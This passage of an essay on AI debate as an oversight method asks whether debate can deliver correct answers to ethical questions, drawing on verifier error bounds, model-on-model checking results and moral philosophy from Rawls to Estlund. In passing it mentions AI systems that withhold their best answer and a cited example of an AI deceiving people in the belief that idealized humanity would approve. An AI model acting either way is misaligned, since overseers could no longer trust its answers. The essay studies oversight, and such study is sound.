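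Moral arguments can share an assumption in the same way. Alice might give ten arguments for paying kidney donors, about fairness, freedom, lives saved and so on, which all assume that a deal is fair if informed adults agree to it. If Ruth accepts that assumption, Bob may be unable to defeat any of them, and the case will look much stronger than it is. Asking more judges may not help, because people's biases are highly correlated with each other and over time, according to UK AISI. Bob can at least point out that all ten arguments depend on the same assumption, and judges can check this without knowing whether the assumption is true.

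We need a standard to call the assumption itself an error. Bowkis and colleagues have one, because there is a fact about whether an AI model is pursuing its own goals. They suggest testing oversight methods on tasks with known answers, such as questions that are hard for beginners but easy for experts, or research problems that scientists solved after the AI system's training data ends.

The closest moral counterpart would be a dispute that people now regard as settled, such as whether women should vote. Researchers could give judges only the arguments available in 1880 and see whether debate led them to today's answer, but they would then be using today's opinion as the answer key. Physicists in 1880 were just as sure of the aether, but experiments helped to correct them. No comparable experiment could show that Maria or Daniel is wrong about presumed consent.

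### A verifier who makes mistakes

Zhang and colleagues, who allow the person checking a claim to be wrong about it, take the other side of the dilemma from most debate theory. A single AI system defends a claim while the person checks details of it. The guarantee against false claims depends on two bounds:

- *q* is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly;
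- *c* is the lowest chance that the person carries out the check correctly.

In the worst case, every check that the person gets wrong lets the claim through. The chance that a false claim passes is then at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The person keeps a score that starts at 1, multiplies it by 1/q̄ after each passed check, and rejects the claim if any check fails. If the person accepts only once the score reaches 1/δ, the chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most δ, however the AI system behaves.

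Many weak checks can be impractical. Suppose the conference schedule in their example must meet 100 requirements, and each check tests one at random. A faulty schedule may violate only one, so *q* is 0.99. If *c* is 0.9, then q̄ is 0.991, and the organizer needs 332 passed checks to bring δ down to 5%. A correct schedule could also fail whenever the organizer makes a mistake, so it is guaranteed only a 0.9³³² chance of passing all 332 checks, which is practically zero.

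Stronger checks work much better. In another example, a person verifies a large matrix multiplication using five random tests that each catch at least half of all errors. If people are as reliable as Zhang and colleagues assume, a false result gets through at most 3.3% of the time, and a true one passes at least 91.1% of the time. Redoing the whole calculation correctly would catch every error, but Zhang and colleagues assume that people complete this longer task correctly only 93.8% of the time, so up to 6.2% of false results could get through.

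Zhang and colleagues exclude contested judgments from their guarantees, and the formula shows why. Suppose Daniel is right that clause 212 is wrong because nobody may take organs without explicit consent. If none of the checks concerns consent, the clause passes every time and *q* is 1. If one does but Maria carries it out, she always passes the clause, so *c* is 0 for that check. In both cases q̄ is 1, and each passed check multiplies the score by 1. A thousand passed checks would be no evidence that the clause is acceptable, and we could know we were in this situation only if we already knew that Daniel was right.

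The bounds carry over where people have agreed on the standard. If a constitution lists the rights that every law must respect, a person can check a bill against the list, and researchers can plant violations in test bills and measure how often people miss them. An error is then a failure to apply the list. The calculation does not cover whether the list is complete or gives the rights their proper weight.

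A verifier's approval is weak evidence that an answer is correct when nobody knows the verifier's error rates. Zhang and colleagues report simulations in which the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, about its answers. On 198 difficult science questions, Haiku accepted unchanged 101 of the 151 answers that were correct from the start and only 7 of the 47 wrong ones. On 513 harder questions, it accepted 24 of 96 correct answers and 134 of 417 wrong ones, so a wrong answer was slightly more likely to pass than a correct one. Haiku was still questioning answers and approving some of them, and detecting that its approval no longer favoured correct ones required the answer key.

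### Settling for a best guess

UK AISI suggests that, instead of correctness, researchers might prove the weaker claim that a debate returns the system's best guess even when nobody can be certain of the answer. It tentatively defines honesty to mean that no small circuit, or simple test, can do much better than chance at telling the system's correct runs from its incorrect ones. Any remaining mistakes would then follow no pattern that such a test could detect. If researchers could prove that a protocol has this property, it would offer some protection against a system that withholds its best answer.

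The definition still sorts runs into correct and incorrect. On presumed consent, a system could make its best guess about what Maria would say after a year of thought, what most people would say, or what is right regardless of anyone's opinion. These guesses may differ, and each could be honest. Developers would have to decide which of these questions the system is supposed to answer before they could test it for honesty.

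## Whether a considered verdict can make an answer correct

The choice would be easier if an answer were right because Maria would reach it after enough thought. A guess about her considered view would then also be a guess about what is right. Several philosophical theories hold something close to this, and offer a way out of the dilemma about error. Ruth's answer today could be mistaken, because she might withdraw it on reflection, but the standard would be her own considered view rather than an outside answer key.

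On such a theory, the theorems about debate could support more than faithfulness to a judge. The argument has three premises:

1. A well-played debate returns M(H), the result of the full procedure.
2. M(H) is what the judge would conclude after ideal reflection.
3. The right answer to an ethical question is what the judge would conclude after ideal reflection.

It follows that a well-played debate returns the right answer. The theorems establish premise 1 under their conditions on H, M and the debaters. Premise 2 is a claim about people and about how well M is written, and premise 3 is a claim about ethics, so the theorems do not support either.

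In the kidney example both were false, since the full procedure, the improved Ruth and the judge-independent truth each supported a different rule. But the example stipulated those differences, so it proves only that the answers can differ.

### What kind of procedure debate is

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the political philosopher John Rawls distinguished three ways a procedure can relate to a just result. Suppose two people want to share a cake equally. If one cuts and the other chooses first, each gets at least half by her own estimate. Rawls calls this perfect procedural justice, because there is a standard for the right result that doesn't depend on the procedure, and the procedure is sure to meet it.

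A criminal trial is a case of imperfect procedural justice. The standard for a correct outcome is again independent of the procedure, since a court should convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, but no rules of evidence always achieve this. Fair gambling is a case of pure procedural justice. If people willingly place fair bets, any resulting distribution of money is fair, and there is no other standard for judging it.

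Like cutting the cake, the prime-counting debate reliably gives the right result, provided that the judge can test whether a single number is prime and both sides play perfectly. A debate before an ordinary person about a factual question, such as whether payments would increase the number of transplants, is more like a trial. The question has a correct answer, but the judge may get it wrong.

An ethical debate is also like a trial if there are moral truths that do not depend on the judge. Even if there are none, debate has a standard outside the exchange, M(H), which theorists designed it to meet. A sceptic about moral truth can therefore still say that a badly played debate gave the wrong result. This makes debate unlike gambling, where the result is right because the game led to it. It remains open whether M(H) itself can make an answer right.

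A considered verdict cannot make an answer correct in the way that fair gambling makes its outcome fair. Rawls stressed that people must actually carry out such a procedure for its result to count. Nobody may take your money just because you could have lost it in a fair bet. But M is far too long for anyone to run, and debate is only a quicker way to find out what it would output. If M(H) settles what is right, a merely hypothetical result must be able to do that, as premise 3 assumes.

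### The Euthyphro contrast

The question of whether a verdict can make something right goes back to Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Euthyphro is prosecuting his own father for murder and feels sure that this is pious. When Socrates asks him what piety is, Euthyphro answers that it is what the gods love. Socrates objects that one god may love what another hates, much as Maria and Daniel disagree about presumed consent, so they change the definition to what all the gods love.

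Socrates then asks whether the gods love a pious act because it is pious, or it is pious because they love it. Euthyphro agrees that they love it because it is pious. But an act is dear to the gods only because they love it. So piety cannot be the same as being dear to the gods, even if the gods love every pious act and no others.

The philosopher Crispin Wright named this disagreement the Euthyphro contrast. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* explains, both men can accept that an act is pious if and only if the gods love it. They disagree about what the piety consists in. The same two readings are open for a judge:

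a rule is right ⇔ Ruth would judge it right after ideal reflection.

Someone who sides with Socrates would say that ideal reflection lets Ruth detect which rule is right. Someone who sides with Euthyphro would say that her judgment makes the rule right, perhaps in the way that a tomato is red because it looks red to normal people in daylight.

The three-premise argument works on both readings, but the reasons for believing premise 3 differ. On the detecting reading, we need evidence that Ruth's reflection reliably leads to the truth, and we couldn't collect it without the missing answer key. The making reading doesn't require this evidence, but we must be able to describe ideal reflection without mentioning the right answer. If "ideal" just means "whatever would lead Ruth to the right answer", the equivalence is trivially true. The same applies to "free of moral bias" if a moral bias is a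 tendency to get moral questions wrong.

Debate theory defines membership in the language L by a verdict, as Euthyphro defined piety. A bill belongs to L solely because M(H) accepts it. This definition is harmless as long as L is only a name for a set, but it is controversial to say that the bills in L are the morally acceptable ones.

### Ideal observers and ideal advisors

Philosophers who take the making reading have proposed different people for Ruth's role. Roderick Firth's ideal observer theory, from 1952, is the most impersonal proposal. It holds that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. The observer knows all the non-moral facts, imagines them vividly, has no personal stake, stays calm, is consistent and is otherwise a normal person. Maria and Daniel could both be wrong on this theory, since neither is such an observer.

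Ideal advisor theories start from a particular person. According to Peter Railton, what is good for you is what you would want yourself to pursue if you were fully and vividly informed about your situation and made no errors of reasoning. The advisor is this idealized version of you, and she considers your situation rather than her own. For example, she would want you to take a map in a city you don't know, even if she knows it by heart.

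David Lewis (1989) proposed that something is a value if we would be disposed to desire to desire it once we had imagined it as fully as possible. Michael Smith (1994) holds that a person has reason to do what her fully rational self would want her to do in her actual circumstances. He also thinks that all fully rational people would want the same things in the same circumstances, and he accepts that if they would not, there are no moral facts.

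Irving and Askell's target, the answer a person would give with her limitations removed, belongs to this family. They call it reflective equilibrium, Rawls's term for a method of revising one's views, but they describe an improved person. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, they say that a right answer exists "as a meaningful concept" even where nobody can give it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, applies the idea to all of humanity. AI systems would aim for what humanity would collectively want if people were more rational, knowledgeable and united. *Position* (2026), a paper on which values AI systems should follow, points out that the proposal still defines correctness by what humanity would want, however much it idealizes people.

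Premise 3 is an ideal advisor theory applied to moral questions, with the judge as her own advisor. On Firth's theory, premise 2 would have to be that M(H) is what an ideal observer would approve of. That is harder to satisfy, because M queries a person who has a particular upbringing and may have a relative on the waiting list.

### A million short answers

Premise 2 has some merit, because M can cover far more considerations than Ruth could think of, and the debaters can explain facts she doesn't know. Answering a million questions from M, at ten minutes each, would take Ruth 19 years of uninterrupted thought.

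But nobody here has thought for 19 years. H stands for Ruth as she is now, and its definition doesn't include learning. M queries that same Ruth a million times, so when she answers the last question, she has learned nothing from the other 999,999. M may average out her random slips, but not the effect of her picturing a donor with savings every time.

The designers could write M to correct some of this, for instance by always describing a donor's debts before asking about consent. But they would have to know in advance what Ruth tends to overlook, whereas an ideally reflective Ruth could discover it herself.

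### Revising judgments and principles together

Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium raises a deeper problem for premise 2. It is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*. A person starts with her considered judgments, which are those she makes when she is reasonably well informed, is not frightened or upset, and does not stand to gain from the outcome. She then looks for principles that would explain these judgments. When a principle and a judgment conflict, she may revise either, and she continues until they agree.

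Suppose Ruth judges that a person in debt should not sell a kidney, even for a large sum. She also finds it plausible that adults may be paid for any risk they are free to take for nothing. Since people in debt may give a kidney away, this principle permits the sale. She could drop her judgment or limit the principle to people who can afford to refuse. But the limited principle also counts against paying people in debt for dangerous work on fishing boats, which she had never objected to. She then has to reconsider her view of that work or change the principle again.

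In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person fits principles to her initial judgments and makes only minor corrections. Rawls favours the wide kind, as does Norman Daniels, who developed the method further. In wide reflective equilibrium, the person considers every plausible principle, the arguments for and against each one, and relevant theories from psychology, economics and other fields, and she may revise any of her judgments. Daniels adds that these background theories need some support from judgments other than those the principles already rest on, since otherwise the theories add nothing.

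An oracle always gives the same answer to the same query, so if H accepts both the principle about risk and the judgment about donors in debt, it will accept both whenever M queries it. M can detect the conflict but can resolve it only by a rule written beforehand, such as "judgments override principles". The result is at best something like a narrow equilibrium.

M could get around this by keeping a list of Ruth's current views and including the whole list in each question. M might ask, "You hold these twelve views, and these two conflict. Which would you give up?" After every answer, M would update the list and ask again. Each new list makes a different question, so H can answer differently as the list changes and still be a fixed function. A fixed oracle is compatible with a judge who revises her views, so the objection does not refute premise 2 by itself.

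The repair has several problems, though. Ruth would have to answer for a person who has gone through long reflection, using only a summary of it. She could read that she had come to accept a principle without being convinced by it. Michael DePaul, who defends the method, allows for outright moral conversions, such as coming to share the outlook of Marx or Nietzsche. Before such a conversion, Ruth may be a poor judge of what she would say after it.

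The questions would also become very long. Rawls himself doubted that anybody could consider all the possible principles and arguments. One early answer can redirect everything that follows, so such a procedure is unlikely to be stable. Cross-examination would still work, since it doesn't require stability, but an honest Alice would have to write out the entire history of Ruth's imagined reflection.

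*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) compares AI training to the search for reflective equilibrium. In this comparison, people's ratings of a model's answers correspond to considered judgments, the cycles in which developers and models criticize and revise those answers correspond to the search itself, and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour test whether the result holds up. The comparison fits the model, whose answers change in each cycle, but for premise 2 the judge's own views would have to change.

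### More than one place to stop

Premise 2 also assumes that there is a single conclusion the judge would reach. Rawls conceded that there may be no unique equilibrium even for one person, and that the principles she settles on may depend on the course of her reflection. Ruth could resolve the conflict between her views on kidneys and fishing boats by becoming stricter about dangerous work or more permissive about kidneys, and either position might survive all further argument.

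Expertise does not seem to remove this dependence. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in 2015 that the order and wording of cases affected professional philosophers' judgments, and that neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effect. Defenders of the method answer that a person who knows about such effects can allow for them, but she can do so only if she notices the effect and can tell which of her two conflicting judgments to keep.

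M(H) has a single value because the order of M's questions is fixed. If Ruth has several possible equilibria, M(H) is at most one of them, and the person who wrote M has chosen it for her, perhaps without realizing it. We could weaken premise 2 to the claim that M(H) is one of the conclusions she might reach, but premise 3 would then have to be that every conclusion she might reach is right, even those that contradict each other.

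Unlike premise 3, premise 2 can be partly tested by experiment, because it compares two facts about the judge. Researchers could choose a small moral question, run M in full with one person, then give that person a month to study the question and see whether the two conclusions agree. They would not need to know which conclusion is right. A month of study is far from ideal reflection, but frequent disagreement would still be strong evidence against premise 2. Irving and Askell hope only that debate approximates the reflective answer, and this test would give some idea of how close it comes.

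### Whether the ideal judge is a possible person

Even if premise 2 holds, premise 3 requires that the ideal judge be a possible person and that this person's conclusions deserve authority. Critics have questioned both requirements, mainly in discussions of what is good for a person.

In *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), Sobel recalls an example from his 1994 paper. A fully informed person comparing all the lives open to her would have to know what each is like from the inside, including every possible first kiss. But someone who has had many kisses can no longer experience one the way someone who has never kissed anyone would.

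*Against utilitarianism*, an outline of the 1994 paper on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes two ways she might gain the experiences. If she remembers each life while living the next, her memories distort the later lives. If she forgets each life before beginning the next, her ranking of the lives may depend on which one she is living, and it is unclear which ranking should count.

Connie Rosati made a related argument in 1995. According to a review by Norlin (1995), Rosati compares a life of sympathetic attention to others with a life of resolute obtuseness. A normal person must already have a certain sort of character to appreciate either life fully. An advisor who could appreciate both would be so changeable that she would have no character of her own on which to base a preference.

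Rosati also argues that a person may not care what her advisor thinks. Someone who lacks empathy has no obvious reason to follow the advice of a version of herself who has it, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order the dessert that a chocolate-loving version of herself would choose.

Ruth's task is different because she is judging a rule, not choosing a life. Still, to judge it with full understanding, she would have to know what it is like to need a transplant, to owe more than she could ever repay, and to believe that a body must be buried whole. It isn't clear that someone who knew all this would still be Ruth, or that Ruth would have reason to defer to her.

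Defenders have several replies. Norlin thinks Rosati has shown the ideal advisor to be puzzling but not impossible. He adds that her arguments count only against theories that require the advisor to know everything, and that a theory could instead require only what the person is capable of knowing. According to the LessWrong outline, Stephen Campbell argued in a 2006 thesis that a ranking of lives can be accurate without being perfectly precise. A commenter on the outline suggests that some pairs of lives may have no ranking at all. On the question of authority, Beaulieu suggests in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that we count a person's ideals among her motives. If someone who lacks empathy wishes she had more, her empathetic self would then speak for something she cares about.

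Norlin's modest version suits debate best, since M can use only what the judge can understand. But the more closely the ideal judge resembles the real one, the easier it is to believe that M(H) matches the ideal judge's conclusions (premise 2) and the harder it is to believe that those conclusions determine what is right (premise 3).

### Why improve the judge at all

David Enoch raised a different objection in *Why Idealize?* (2005). If you want to know the time, it makes sense to check your watch's battery, because the time doesn't depend on your watch and a weak battery could make the reading wrong. If your watch's reading determined what time it was, checking the battery would be pointless, since any reading would be correct.

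The natural reason to correct Ruth's picture of a donor with savings before we take her word is that it might lead her to the wrong answer. But this assumes that the right answer is independent of her judgment, as it is on the detecting reading. If her judgment makes the rule right, her judgment with the false picture should serve just as well. Enoch concludes that theories on Euthyphro's side either give answers that hardly anyone accepts or avoid them by requiring the improvement, a step they cannot explain.

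Sobel answers that someone who holds that our desires determine what is good for us can consistently ask for accurate information, because a desire based on a false picture is not really a desire for the thing as it is. The information serves the same purpose as the precautions in a careful test of which ice cream you like best. The testers have you cleanse your palate between flavours, make sure you are equally hungry each time, and vary the order. They do this so that you find out what each flavour is like, not because they already know which one is your favourite.

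Enoch admits that his objection is much weaker against philosophers who openly propose to revise our ordinary idea of value, and Sobel notes that many prominent defenders of such theories do so. Enoch stood by the objection in a further reply, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Sobel's answer seems convincing, and it covers the donor with savings. Ruth had misunderstood who would be selling, so she had not approved the actual rule. But the answer justifies only part of what people usually include in ideal reflection. Irving and Askell also want to remove ethical biases, such as favouring one's own group. A judge might know in vivid detail how a policy would affect foreigners and simply care less about them. She has no misunderstanding to correct, so designers need another reason to remove her bias. The natural one is that the bias leads to wrong answers, which takes them back to the detecting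 reading.

Sobel defends theories about what is good for a person, and thinks his answer also works for theories about what a person has reason to do. A theory of what is morally right would need a further argument, because it concerns what people owe to others as well as what they want.

### Whether reflection can end in error

Moral realists, who believe in moral truths independent of anyone's judgment, reject premise 3 on the making reading because a person might reflect perfectly and still be wrong. The standard extreme case is someone who firmly believes that we ought to kill people at random. If he is consistent and confident enough, he may still hold that belief after every revision of his views.

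One reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article compares him to a scientist with an unshakeable belief in creationism, who can follow scientific procedure and still reach absurd results. We don't blame the procedure for that. But the comparison helps the realist, because we call the creationist wrong based on how old the Earth is, whatever he would conclude after more reflection.

The philosophers who developed reflective equilibrium do not rely on premise 3. Rawls wrote that the method is "a kind of psychology" and does not presuppose objective moral truths. An earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, by Daniels, presents it as an account of justification, in contrast to an account of truth. T. M. Scanlon, who also defends the method, says we can accept that someone has searched for equilibrium conscientiously without accepting that her principles are justified.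 He says we should look at where her reflection departed from ours and ask who made the better decision there. If neither did, both views may be equally justified.

So if M(H) matched Ruth's reflective equilibrium, these philosophers could conclude at most that she may be justified in accepting the verdict. Some realists, such as David Brink, go a little further and treat such an equilibrium as evidence of moral truth. Evidence can mislead, so this would support only a weaker version of premise 3, on the detecting reading.

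Smith can say that the man who favours random killing is not fully rational, because fully rational people would converge and the rest of us would not come to favour it. But nobody has shown that people would converge, and Irving and Askell expect disagreement to persist even after ideal reflection. If they are right, and Smith is right that moral facts require convergence, then there are no moral facts, and no debate could find the right answer to an ethical question.

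Relativists can accept the disagreement by saying that a rule may be right relative to Maria and wrong relative to Daniel. Irving and Askell come close to this view for some questions when they write that correctness "may be local". In an experiment called the trust game, one player hands over money and another decides how much to return. It may be correct to return at least half in one community, while another may have a different norm. If relativism is true and premise 2 holds, each judge's debate returns the truth relative to that judge. Maria's and Daniel's verdicts on clause 212 would then both be correct, without contradicting each other.

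Recent writing on AI raises both weaker and stronger objections to premise 3. *Justice After Identity* (2026) treats human preferences as evidence for what AI systems should do, not as the final standard, because popularity does not make a discriminatory policy just. A defender of premise 3 can agree, and add that people would withdraw their support after ideal reflection. A realist holds that the policy would be unjust even if they continued to support it.

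*Position* partly agrees with the realist. In its example, an AI system concludes that an idealized humanity would approve of some well-meant deception. Under coherent extrapolated volition, that system would deceive people. The paper instead proposes a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that even humanity's idealized wishes may not override. It defends these as preconditions for pursuing almost any goal, so its argument doesn't need the realist's moral truths. Above the floor, it leaves room for different values.

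### Who gets to decide

Relativism may be enough for a private decision. If Maria wants advice on whether to register as a donor herself, she may be satisfied with an answer that is right relative to her own considered values. But Clause 212 would also apply to Daniel, who could reasonably ask why her values should govern what happens to his body. So for a policy, we need to know both which answer is right and whose decision binds people who disagree with it.

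On one view, a political decision binds everyone if a fair procedure produced it, whether or not it is right by some further standard. The argument is that people will go on disagreeing about justice, each deserves an equal say, and a majority vote gives them one. On this view, political decisions resemble Rawls's example of gambling.

David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that a procedure for making laws needs more than fairness, because tossing a coin would also give each side the same chance and would take much less time than an election. He thinks we value elections and public discussion partly because they tend to produce better laws than chance would. On his view, epistemic proceduralism, a law can bind people because it came from a procedure with this tendency, even when the law itself is a mistake. For a similar reason, officials must respect a jury's verdict even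 if the jury got the case wrong, but they would have no such duty if the jury had tossed a coin.

Estlund also requires that the case for the procedure be acceptable to all reasonable points of view. He calls it a fallacy to conclude that someone has the right to rule just because they are an expert, even if they really do know best.

A debate before one judge doesn't clearly satisfy either view. It is fair to Alice and Bob because they play by matching rules, but it is unfair to the citizens because only one of them has a say. Estlund's view requires evidence that the debate tends to reach answers that are right by a standard independent of the judge. Researchers could collect that evidence for the factual parts of a policy, but for the moral parts they would again need an answer key. Even with good evidence, Daniel could reasonably object to a procedure in which Maria alone answers the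 question about consent.

The stochastic protocol in effect draws the judge by lot, which would give every citizen an equal chance to supply the answer. That is fair in the way gambling is fair, and Estlund's remark about coins applies to it. The fairness also depends on actually asking people, but once trained debaters predict the answers, a citizen's say is only a model's forecast of what she would have said.

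The choice of judge would not matter in one case, where M(H) was the same for every citizen, because the verdict would then favour nobody's outlook over anyone else's. The later Rawls hoped for this kind of agreement in an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religious and moral outlooks support the same political principles, each for their own reasons. Irving's proposal for withstanding a fraction ε of wrong answers approximates this agreement when designers use ε to allow for disagreement. The shared verdict could still be false if everyone had the same blind spot, and no such agreement exists on clause 212.

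What a well-played debate delivers therefore depends on the view one holds about ethics or about political authority:

| View | What the theorem delivers | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| What follows from the judge's present answers is right for her | The right answer for this judge | M combines her answers as she would |
| What the judge would conclude after ideal reflection is right for her (ideal advisor) | M(H), which may differ from that conclusion | M(H) matches it, and there is only one such conclusion |
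| What an ideal observer would approve of is right for everyone | M(H) for one particular judge | The judge's stake, mood and ignorance make no difference to M(H) |
| Moral facts exist only if all fully rational people would converge | M(H) for one particular judge | People would converge, and M(H) matches what they would agree on |
| Reflective equilibrium justifies a view but doesn't make it true | At most a view that the judge is justified in holding | M lets her revise judgments and principles together |
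| Moral truth is independent of every judge (realism) | What follows from the judge's answers | Those answers, combined by M, reliably lead to the truth |
| A policy binds people if a fair procedure produced it | A verdict that is fair to the debaters | Every citizen has an equal say |
| A policy binds people if the procedure tends to be right (Estlund) | A procedure that reliably returns M(H) | M(H) tends to be right by an independent standard, and all reasonable points of view can accept the procedure |
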